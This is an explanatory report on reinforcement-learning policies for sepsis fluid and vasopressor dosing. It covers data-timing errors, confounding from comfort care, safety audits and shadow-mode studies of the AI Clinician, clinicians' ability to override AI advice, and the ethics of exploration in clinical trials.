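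Most sepsis studies divide a patient's stay into four-hour blocks and take one state and one action from each. The state summarizes all the measurements in the block, including some made after the doctor chose the treatment. In May 2026 Shengpu Tang and colleagues reported that this mismatch had distorted much of the research on sepsis.

In an invented example, a patient's mean arterial pressure averages 58 between 4 and 8 a.m. At 8 it is 50, and the doctor starts a vasopressor at 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The pressure rises to 66 at 9, 74 at 10 and 78 at 11. The four readings from 8 to 11 average 67, above the usual target of 65. At noon the doctor cuts the dose to 0.1.

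| Block | Average pressure | Dose in this block | Dose in the next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. | 58 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 8 a.m. to noon | 67 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Noon to 4 p.m. | 70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The faulty method pairs each average with the dose in the same block. In the first row, a patient with a pressure of 58 appears to have received no drug and then improved to 67. The drug caused that improvement, but the computer counts it as a result of giving no drug. In the second row, the doctor appears to have given a high dose to a patient whose pressure was already adequate.

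The error matters when the system gives advice. At noon, it must use the average pressure of 67 to recommend a dose for the next four hours. The faulty data show doctors giving 0.3 in this situation, but this doctor gave 0.1.

Shifting the doses back by one step corrects this error by pairing each state with the dose in the next block. After the correction, the patient in the example has a pressure of 58, receives a dose of 0.3, and improves to 67.

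According to Emory University, where Tang works, about 80% of the papers the team examined had the error, including earlier work by the team. Policies learned from misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, such a policy left mortality unchanged, but mortality fell by 8 to 10% after the correction.

The simulations suggest that the timing error alone can cancel the benefit of a learned policy. They are weaker evidence of how large that benefit would be in a hospital, and the same is true of the gains in Choudhary and colleagues' simulator.

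Tang suspects that researchers carried over a habit from models that predict who will develop sepsis. Those models can safely use everything in a block if the outcome comes later, but a treatment policy can use only what the doctor could have known before choosing the treatment. Anyone who wants to rely on an older sepsis policy would therefore need to check how its developers paired states with doses and retrain it if necessary.

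### Shorter steps

Even with correct pairing, four-hour steps may be too long. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in 18,377 intensive-care stays from Boston, using the corrected pairing. They trained the policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give. In one version, they used similar cases to estimate how likely doctors were to give each treatment, then kept those estimates fixed. In the other, a neural network learned the probabilities alongside the policy.

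A policy that decides every hour is hard to compare with one that decides every eight hours, so the researchers tested each policy on data divided into each of the four step lengths and converted the doses to match. For example, an eight-hour choice became the same dose level repeated for eight one-hour steps.

The table shows the results on one-hour data for the version with fixed probabilities. On a scale where survival scores 100 and death 0, the doctors' policy scored 94.1.

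| Step length in training | Estimated score | 95% confidence interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1 to 98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0 to 99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6 to 96.4 | 50 |

Across all the tests of this version, Sun and Tang judged the one-hour and two-hour policies the best and most stable. The evidence for this is weak, because the confidence intervals overlap and all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9 on four-hour data. With the neural network version the ranking changed, and in 9 of 16 tests the effective sample size was below the researchers' minimum.

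Shorter steps let a policy react to a sudden fall in blood pressure, but they also make it harder to evaluate on old records, because they add decisions to every stay. Among the candidate policies, the effective sample size reached more than 350 on data with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

### A simulated trial of fixed time blocks

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, used simulated patients so they could compare a policy's estimated value with the results of applying it. Of the 50 offline healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had converted the records to regular time intervals.

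Researchers first examined data from real intensive-care patients on insulin drips. A doctor measures blood glucose and then adjusts the insulin, often within the same block of time. If a dataset pairs the new dose with measurements from the previous block, the glucose reading that prompted the change appears to come after it. This reversal affected more than 70% of the measurements and adjustments that fell in the same block, and longer blocks made it more common. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate decisions into one.

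The same problem remains in the corrected version of the blood pressure example. The doctor reacted to the reading of 50 at 8 a.m., but the data show a reaction to the earlier average of 58. The reading of 50 is counted as part of the drug's result. Shifting the doses by one block keeps future information out of the state, but it can't restore the order of events within a block.

To measure the damage, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies, modified so that decisions came at irregular intervals. An artificial clinician, trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, treated 30 virtual patients to produce the training data. The researchers prepared four versions of those data: one with the original timing, one with a decision filled in every ten minutes, one averaged over two-hour blocks, and one averaged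 over four-hour blocks. They trained three offline methods on each version and tested the resulting policies on the virtual patients.

With the original timing, the two methods designed to improve on the data clearly outperformed the artificial clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the artificial clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. A simpler task, in which an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding hazards, gave very similar results.

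Fitted Q evaluation did not detect this damage. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour blocks, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved, while its estimates with the original timing were reasonably accurate. Frost and colleagues think the overestimates arose because the learning methods search for treatments that appear successful in the altered data, including some that appear so only because of the averaging. An evaluation that learns from the same data also gives those treatments a high value.

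Filling in a decision every ten minutes did not solve the problem, although the estimates for those policies were also fairly accurate. The policies learned to rely on frequent chances to correct a dose, which is dangerous if the next chance comes two hours later. They also did worse than expected when they could adjust the dose every ten minutes. A two-hour infusion had become twelve decisions, with more opportunities for one mistake to lead to another.

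The size of these effects may not carry over to sepsis. The simulator tracks fewer measurements than an intensive-care unit, and its decision times were random, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Still, doctors adjust vasopressors in response to blood pressure much as they adjust insulin in response to glucose, and four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research.

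Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using a semi-Markov method, which allows the interval between decisions to vary. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, discuss this approach for medical records. If $\tau$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the reward collected in between, the learning target becomes

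$$r + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the method multiplies the next state's value by 0.99 if the next decision comes one hour later, and by about 0.94 if it comes six hours later. Only one of the 50 studies in the review explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

The original recorded times can also be inaccurate, because staff may enter a treatment some time after giving it. A doctor who checks a patient and decides not to change the dose may record nothing, so the decision is missing from the data.

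### When care turns to comfort

Some errors come from facts missing from the records. When a patient is dying despite treatment, the doctors and the family may agree to stop trying to prolong life and focus on comfort. The doctors then withdraw the vasopressor. The data show lactate rising, the dose falling and the patient dying, but often not that the purpose of care had changed. Because that decision affected both the treatment and the outcome, it is an unmeasured confounder.

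Suppose 100 patients have the same high lactate. Doctors give 60 of them a vasopressor at a dose of 0.4, and 36 survive. The other 40 receive comfort care, so they get no vasopressor, and all die.

A model that imitates doctors by minimizing its squared error will recommend the average dose, 0.24, to every such patient, which is 40% less than the patients under active treatment received. The same missing fact can lead a method that learns from survival to recommend too much treatment. In the data, survival is 60% with the drug and zero without it, so the method attributes the whole difference to the drug.

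In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for signs of the first mistake. They audited a decision transformer, a neural network that predicts the doctor's next dose from the patient's measurements, earlier doses and a target for future reward. They compared it with their own model, which does not receive earlier doses as input and so cannot simply continue a pattern of withdrawal.

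For each test patient, they set lactate to a fixed value for the previous 24 hours and left the other measurements unchanged. They tried 15 values, from very low to very high, and recorded the average intensity of the recommended treatment, with fluid and vasopressor combined. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises. The decision transformer's recommended intensity instead fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. The other model's recommended intensity rose by about 10%.

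The decision transformer did better on standard measures. Its squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other model, and its fitted Q evaluation score was 65.3, compared with 63.4. If doctors reduced treatment for patients receiving comfort care, a model that copies those reductions will match the records better.

Ren and Liao also tested vasopressor recommendations separately. They lowered blood pressure alone, then lowered it while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens when a patient is collapsing. The decision transformer responded almost identically in both cases. In a newer database from the same hospital, it recommended less vasopressor for the signs of collapse than for low blood pressure alone.

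These recommendations are unsafe whatever caused them, but comfort care is only a plausible explanation. The records did not label the goal of care, so the researchers could not check whether the pattern came from patients receiving comfort care. Their data preparation also followed the AI Clinician's, which leaves out patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment, so either that filter missed many such patients or something else contributed. Changing lactate while holding everything else fixed can also create combinations of measurements that no real patient has.

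The comparison does not show which feature of the second model helped. Its training hid earlier doses and also gave extra weight to cases where doctors gave a nonzero dose. The extra weight alone might make the model withdraw treatment less often. Ren and Liao present the audit as a screen that can reject a policy, and they say a policy that passes would still need testing on patients.

### Another department, another hospital

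A policy can also fail when it is used in a setting where the data are different. Clinicians make many of the most important sepsis decisions in the emergency department, before a patient reaches intensive care. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the AI Clinician could be useful there and found that many of the measurements it needs were often missing.

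Missing measurements are a serious obstacle to using the AI Clinician in an emergency department, because it finds a patient's state by comparing 48 variables with 750 centre points. If the laboratory has not yet reported the lactate, someone has to fill in a value, and that value can move the patient into a different state with a different recommended dose. The patients also differ, since the AI Clinician learned from intensive care patients, while an emergency department also treats people who will never need intensive care.

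Using a learned policy in a different intensive-care unit causes other problems, because hospitals treat patients differently. Ren and Liao cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A policy that has learned one hospital's pattern of withdrawal could be badly wrong in another. End-of-life decisions also vary between racial and economic groups, so a policy that learns from them could undertreat some groups more than others.

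Pei and colleagues had to change their sepsis policy considerably before they could evaluate it at a second site. They reduced the 25 dose combinations to five vasopressor levels and blended the policy with local practice. They chose the learned policy's share of the blend by checking the importance weights in a separate group of patients. For example, if local doctors choose a dose 10% of the time and the learned policy chooses it 60% of the time, a blend with a learned-policy share of 0.2 chooses it 20% of the time.

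A good result therefore applies to the blend, not to the policy taken from elsewhere. The researchers blended the comparison policies, including random dosing, in the same way, which also shrinks the differences between the policies.

### What the records cannot reveal

Researchers can find and repair some of these errors without data from new patients. They can check how the code pairs states with doses, and measure the effect of time blocks by returning to the original timestamps. A hospital can count its missing measurements before adopting a policy, although only testing patients more will fill the gaps. If staff recorded the date when a patient moved to comfort care, researchers could remove the later treatment decisions or analyse them separately.

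Unrecorded reasons for treatment are harder to deal with. Two patients may have the same measurements, but an experienced doctor gives one of them more of a drug because that patient looks much sicker. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that such impressions can bias a policy's recommendations and calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true".

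Spear and colleagues describe their check of covariate balance in reweighted records as a test for hidden confounding as well as for badly estimated probabilities. For a single decision between treatment ($A=1$) and no treatment ($A=0$), with $e(S)$ for the probability of treatment given the recorded measurements $S$, the check asks whether

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(A=1)\,S}{e(S)} - \frac{\mathbb{1}(A=0)\,S}{1-e(S)}\right] = 0$$

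They describe this as a test for both hidden confounding and badly estimated probabilities, but stress that passing it is not sufficient. The test can miss hidden confounding completely. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients with high lactate receive a vasopressor, as do 40 of 100 with low lactate. Reweighting gives each of the 20 untreated patients with high lactate a weight of 5, so they count as 100. The other three groups also count as 100 each, so lactate is perfectly balanced between treated and untreated patients.

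Suppose those 20 untreated patients were all receiving comfort care. The balance is still perfect, because the check uses only recorded measurements. But the reweighting counts their 20 deaths as 100, which magnifies the effect of the missing information.

The check is more useful for finding problems in the data that researchers have. Because the sepsis data had passed it for only the first few decisions of a full stay, Spear and colleagues also tried shorter stays. When fluid was the only treatment and stays were limited to five blocks, reweighting improved the balance at all five decisions in the test patients. With all 25 dose combinations, it improved the balance at no more than three decisions at any length they tried. Simpler policies over shorter periods are therefore easier to check, though this gain was not consistent across lengths.

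If an influence was not recorded, researchers can only calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result, as Kalimouttou and colleagues did for vasopressin. They cannot tell from the records whether an influence that strong exists, because that depends on how doctors made their decisions.

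## Have learned sepsis policies been tested on patients?

As of December 2026, no published randomized trial appears to have used a policy learned by reinforcement learning to guide fluid or vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls the lack of such trials a major barrier to using these systems. The OVISS rule for starting vasopressin has not been tested in a randomized trial either. The AI Clinician has come closest to such a test, in a small study that hid its advice from the doctors treating the patients.

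### The AI Clinician in London hospitals

Imperial College London registered the study in March 2022 as observational, so the researchers did not assign treatments. *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary from the UK's Health Research Authority, says the system would run in "shadow mode". The software would calculate doses from hospital records, but the researchers would not pass these doses to the doctors on duty.

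The study protocol, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022), covers four intensive-care units in two hospital groups. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a target of 15 patients, whose consent was not required. The study excludes patients not receiving full active care, so decisions to switch to comfort care should have distorted the results less than they did in the old records.

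Senior intensive-care doctors each chose a fluid and vasopressor dose for a patient, saw the AI Clinician's dose, and chose again. They also rated the system's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers planned to record how often the necessary data were available and how long the software took to respond.

According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, which describes a follow-on study, the evaluators were off duty and saw the patients' data in batches with the names removed. The advice therefore could not help or harm those patients. The evaluators' ratings could show whether experienced doctors found the doses reasonable, but not whether patients would do better on them. With 15 patients, the study was also too small to detect an effect on survival.

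In the follow-on study, the system would run in real time on bedside computers, and its advice could have affected care. Doctors would say whether they would change their prescription because of the advice, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the recommended dose automatically. The researchers planned to enrol 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, and to use the results to prepare for a large randomized trial.

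Neither study appears to have published results. Syfrah (2022), a trial-tracking site, gives August 2024 as the end date of the first study but lists its status as unknown, with no update since October 2023. The follow-on study was due to run from February to June 2023, and its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, has not changed since the planned start.

### Four dangerous choices

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, the same group (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also checked the system's recommendations against a list of clearly dangerous choices. They used a method from safety engineering that defines hazards and then tests whether a system avoids them. Doctors on the team defined four hazards, covering too much and too little of each treatment, and the researchers looked for them in 984,269 decision points from the Boston records.

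| Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | How often doctors made it in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the large veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already retained, and high pressure in the large veins | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

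Pressure in the large veins roughly indicates how full the circulation is. The AI Clinician made three of the four choices less often than doctors did. The difference for the third, which covered only 661 decision points, was not statistically significant. The test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it probably overstated how certain the other differences were.

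Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor in the records had made one of the four choices. They found the size of this penalty by trial and error.

| Who chose the treatment | Dangerous choices | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

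The retrained system made 12% fewer dangerous choices than doctors, but only 6% fewer than the original system. A penalty discourages a choice but doesn't forbid it. A separate check could block these doses whenever a patient's measurements met the conditions. This would prevent all four hazards, but not any that nobody had listed. Festor and colleagues name several that they left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to someone with heart failure.

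The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to the system than it looks. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, which may have been reasonable. Some patients were probably dying, despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed unusually high blood pressure, for example after bleeding around the brain. The system's choices were not based on such reasons, so counting both its choices and the doctors' as mistakes does not show which were safer.

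Festor and colleagues did not measure whether the dangerous choices led to worse outcomes. They estimated each policy's value from the records, at 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for doctors. If the reward still ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, these figures would mean that almost nobody died under the original system and about half of patients died under doctors' care. Neither is believable, so the estimates are weak support for their conclusion that making the system safer reduced its performance only slightly.

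### Would a doctor catch bad advice?

A doctor can reject the AI Clinician's recommendations. This is a safeguard because the doctor can examine the patient and may know things that the records leave out. Several experiments have tested how well this safeguard works.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a data chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, then saw a recommendation and prescribed again. The doctors believed the recommendations came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The recommended dose was dangerously high or low for two of each doctor's six patients.

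The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. They changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The 0.08 change is as large as the upper limit of the AI Clinician's lowest nonzero dose range. Doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor to check it. Two junior doctors who had planned to stop an unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse argued with them.

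A doctor's right to refuse does not protect every patient, because even a small rate of missed errors can add up over a long stay. Suppose 2% of recommendations are unsafe and doctors let 17% of those through. Over 13 independent decisions, about 4% of patients would be exposed to at least one unsafe dose. This may be no worse than ordinary care, in which doctors made the four dangerous choices about 2% of the time without any advice.

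The errors in this experiment were also meant to be recognizable. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a related experiment with six simulated sepsis patients, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels. A dose only moderately wrong for a particular patient would be harder to spot.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better overall than the treating doctors' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors might most want help.

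They then gave 228 US critical care doctors six complex treatment decisions. The most successful group, who saw simple recommendations, chose the best treatment only 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice, so they corrected much of the poor advice. Doctors who saw less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

Other experiments give less reason for confidence. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes one in which people monitored patients remotely and judged who would soon need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but performance collapsed when the AI was badly wrong, even when they could see data that contradicted it. The 2026 review of AI and sepsis care cites a randomized experiment in which a biased model made clinicians'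 diagnoses less accurate, and explaining the model's reasoning did not fully solve the problem. These experiments tested prediction or diagnosis, so they may not show how intensive-care doctors would handle dosing advice.

Doctors may also ignore advice that would have helped. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses in London about the AI Clinician. The researchers showed them the case of a 45-year-old patient whose mean arterial pressure was 96 after ten hours, and who was receiving four times as much vasopressor as the system recommended and about half as much fluid. One nurse objected to giving more fluid because the patient was producing little urine and might become overloaded. A junior doctor said they would follow the system during a night shift only if its advice was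 sensible and matched their own view.

In a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians, reported in HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU*, some ignored the AI Clinician's recommendations and others consistently relied on them. Most accepted part of a recommendation in at least one case, so a patient might receive the suggested fluid dose with a different vasopressor dose. The system learned the value of the two recommended doses together, so its estimate may not apply to the combination the patient receives.

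A learned policy can improve on doctors only where it disagrees with them, so it will have little effect, good or bad, if they follow only the advice they already agree with. When they disagree with it, they often can't reliably tell a better treatment from a harmful one, because trials have not established the best dose. Letting doctors overrule the system therefore protects patients well against gross errors, but less well against plausible mistakes.

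The same difficulty affects tests of whether a system behaves like a doctor. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a plan to show 350 critical care clinicians written cases with treatment plans from either an AI system called AVA or the patient's real doctors. If the clinicians could not tell the two apart, the researchers would treat that as an early sign of safety. This result could rule out bizarre advice, but it could not show that following AVA improves survival.

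### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Nobody has tested the AI Clinician's individual recommendations in a randomized trial. However, it generally recommends less fluid and more vasopressor, and two large trials have compared that approach with giving more fluid first and adding vasopressors later.

*Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports the CLOVERS trial, which took place at 60 US centres. Its patients still had low blood pressure after at least one litre of fluid, and doctors followed the assigned strategy for 24 hours. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Critical Care Reviews, 2026) describes the ARISE FLUIDS trial, which took place at 51 sites, almost all in Australia and New Zealand. Its patients had received one to two litres of fluid and also had raised lactate.

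| | CLOVERS, less fluid | CLOVERS, more fluid | ARISE FLUIDS, less fluid | ARISE FLUIDS, more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 782 | 781 | 481 | 482 |
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,267 ml | 3,400 ml | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 59.0% | 37.2% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Died by day 90 | 14.0% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 67.3% | 59.2% | 76.5% | 67.8% |

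CLOVERS counted only deaths before the patient returned home. The death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with less fluid, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The researchers had hoped to detect a reduction of 4.5 points, but stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to find a difference.

ARISE FLUIDS enrolled its planned 1,000 patients. Its main measure was how many of the first 90 days a patient spent alive and out of hospital, and the median was 76 in both groups. Slightly more patients died in the group that received less fluid, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Doctors reported fluid on the lungs in 0.6% of that group and 5.0% of the other, but they knew which treatment each patient had received, which may have influenced their reports.

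Both approaches therefore seem reasonable for typical patients in well-equipped hospitals, and neither is clearly better at keeping them alive. Doctors in CLOVERS could depart from the assigned strategy whenever they thought it best for the patient, so the results apply to flexible strategies under supervision, not to fixed doses.

The trials also make the AI Clinician's estimated benefit harder to explain. The estimate implied that deaths would fall by more than 7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points at the favourable end of the CLOVERS confidence interval. The comparison is imperfect because the CLOVERS patients were less ill and mostly in emergency departments. But the review of AI and sepsis care also describes a trial in intensive care in which restricting fluid did not reduce deaths. If the AI Clinician's estimated benefit is real, it probably comes mostly from choosing the right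 dose for each patient rather than from giving less fluid overall.

### What an average can hide

A trial can find no average difference between two treatments even when the choice matters a lot for individual patients. In an invented example, half of patients have a 12% risk of death with less fluid and 17% with more, while the other half have the opposite risks. Overall, 14.5% of patients would die whether everyone got less fluid or everyone got more. A policy that always chose the better treatment for each patient would reduce deaths to 12%, while one that always chose the worse treatment would raise them to 17%.

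The same trial result could also occur if the choice made no difference to any patient. Average results are consistent with both explanations, so CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS neither support individualized dosing nor rule it out. After the CLOVERS trial, investigator Matthew Semler was still asking whether some patients need more fluid and others less, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

Groups of patients within a trial are usually too small to show whether a treatment affects them differently. In CLOVERS, the death rate among patients on dialysis was 20 percentage points lower with less fluid, but there were only 73 of these patients, and the confidence interval ran from 42 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Among patients with pneumonia, the death rate was about 2 points higher with less fluid, again with a wide interval. ARISE FLUIDS also found no convincing evidence that any group benefited.

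An imperfect individualized policy would be hard to test. If the policy in the invented example chose the better treatment for 70% of patients, mortality would fall from 14.5% to 13.5%. A trial would need about 38,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

SAEM's *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), a conference summary, describes a system that uses observational data from existing records to predict the best fluid strategy for each emergency patient with sepsis. These predictions face the same confounding problem as the learned policies.

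Policies tailored to each patient can be tested in randomized trials. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, which the 2026 review describes, tested one that doctors, rather than a computer, wrote using knowledge of how the body works. Doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and started vasopressors early in patients whose blood pressure readings suggested that widened blood vessels were the main problem. Patients treated this way needed organ support for less time.

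### An alert that recommends a type of fluid

A US trial, *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE)*, has tested a simpler use of an algorithm in patients with suspected infection. It enrolled 2,012 adults through emergency departments at Emory University's hospitals, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva listing. The trial was about whether to give normal saline or balanced crystalloids, which are salt solutions closer in composition to blood plasma. Earlier trials had not shown a clear overall advantage for either.

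The algorithm sorts patients into groups by how their temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure change over time. Earlier analyses had suggested that patients in one group, Group D, were more likely to survive with balanced crystalloids. When a doctor ordered saline for someone in Group D, the hospital's computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care or to an alert. The alert was a request to switch to a balanced crystalloid unless the doctor had a strong reason to use saline.

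The algorithm identifies a group of patients, and the alert recommends the same kind of fluid to all of them. This is not reinforcement learning, because the algorithm does not learn a sequence of treatments from rewards. It also does not choose how much fluid to give or when to start a vasopressor. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and a favourable result would not show that the AI Clinician's doses are safe.

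The design would still suit a trial of a learned policy. The main analysis compares everyone assigned to an alert with everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. It measures how introducing the system in a hospital affects patients, including when doctors reject good advice or accept bad advice.

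## How does learning on patients put them at risk, and how do clinical trials limit it?

A system that learns from live patients has to explore, because if it always gave the treatment that currently looked best, it might never discover that another was better. But exploring means that some patients get a worse treatment. Clinical trials have the same problem, and researchers have spent decades working out how to limit the harm.

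### Random deviation and Thompson sampling

Epsilon-greedy deviates at random, regardless of how dangerous an option looks. Suppose a system deviates in 10% of decisions and then chooses with equal probability among the 25 sepsis dose combinations. Five of them include the highest vasopressor dose, so even a patient with high blood pressure has a 2% chance of receiving that dose at random at each decision, and about a 23% chance over 13 decisions. These chances do not fall as the system learns from more patients, unless someone lowers the deviation rate.

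Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, gives each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, judging by the results so far. For treatments A and B with unknown survival rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the next patient's chance of receiving B is

$$P(p_B > p_A \mid \text{results so far})$$

Suppose three patients have received each treatment. All three survived on A, and two of the three survived on B. If every survival rate was equally plausible at the start, the calculation is

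$$\int_0^1 12x^2(1-x)\cdot x^4\,dx = \frac{12}{56} \approx 0.21$$

The first part, $12x^2(1-x)$, measures how plausible each survival rate $x$ now is for B, and $x^4$ is the probability that A's rate is lower than $x$. The next patient therefore has a 21% chance of receiving B. One death has more than halved that chance, which would have been 50% with no deaths on either treatment.

As evidence against a treatment builds up, fewer patients receive it, which is a clear advantage over random deviation. But if an early death on the better treatment was bad luck, most of the next patients may receive the worse one until later results correct the mistake. For a series of treatments, a system can draw one plausible set of treatment effects from what it has learned and treat the next patient as if that set were true.

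### Why mistakes are costly

A computer can restart a game after losing, but a mistake in treating a patient can cause permanent harm. The patient may die, an organ damaged by a bad dose may never fully recover, and drug resistance in HIV can last for life.

Delayed outcomes make mistakes harder to correct. If hospitals enrol ten sepsis patients a day and the system learns from survival at 90 days, it will treat about 900 patients before the first result arrives. It could learn sooner from blood pressure, but that may predict survival poorly.

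Even with quick results, learning takes many patients. Suppose 25% of patients die on one treatment and 20% on another, but nobody knows this yet. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the trial) and accept a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. With equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.25\times0.75+0.20\times0.80)}{(0.25-0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

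The group on the worse treatment would have about 55 more deaths than if its patients had received the better one. The same calculation for other death rates shows that detecting a smaller difference between treatments leads to more of these extra deaths.

| Death rates | Patients needed in each group | Extra deaths in the worse group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 79 | 16 |
| 25% and 20% | 1,090 | 55 |
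| 22% and 20% | 6,510 | 130 |

Avoiding trials can lead to more deaths than running them. If the worse treatment is the standard one and nobody tests it, the same 55 extra deaths will occur among every 1,090 patients for as long as doctors use it. But a system that has to compare many doses in many kinds of patient will repeatedly expose patients to worse treatments, unless what it learns about one kind of patient also applies to others.

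### The first use of a policy learned from records

A hospital could follow a policy learned offline without letting it explore or learn further. The first use would still be an experiment, because the evidence for the policy came from patients whom doctors treated differently. For example, the AI Clinician would give vasopressors to more patients than doctors did, and nobody has observed what would happen to those additional patients.

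A fixed policy that wrongly rates a harmful dose as best will give it to every patient in the same state, whereas an exploring system might give it to one in fifty. If a hospital puts all its patients on the new policy at once, it has no comparison group, so it can't tell whether a rise in deaths came from the policy, a bad influenza season or a change in which patients it admits. Randomizing some patients to ordinary care lets the hospital separate the policy's effect from these other causes, and limits how many patients are exposed if the policy is harmful.

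### Uncertainty and consent

Research ethics usually permits randomization only under equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Evidence-based uncertainty* distinguishes one doctor's uncertainty from the medical community's. A doctor who prefers one treatment may still enrol patients, as long as informed experts reasonably disagree.

The large fluid trials in sepsis met this standard because doctors already used both strategies. Choosing at random among all 25 dose combinations would not meet it, because some patients in shock would get no fluid and no vasopressor, which no expert would defend. Researchers would have to limit the choices for each kind of patient to treatments that a reasonable expert might give. Some learning algorithms restrict exploration in a similar way.

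Participants, or someone acting for them, normally also have to consent. Many people with severe sepsis are sedated or confused, so a relative may have to decide quickly. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) describes how a US health system had to arrange remote consent when it joined a COVID-19 trial of hospital patients.

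Informed consent is even harder to obtain when the chance of being assigned each treatment changes during the trial. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, note that participants often misunderstand even ordinary trials, and that statisticians have also struggled with the drawbacks of adaptive methods. Telling participants their current chances could also reveal which treatment is doing better so far.

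### Monitoring boards and stopping boundaries

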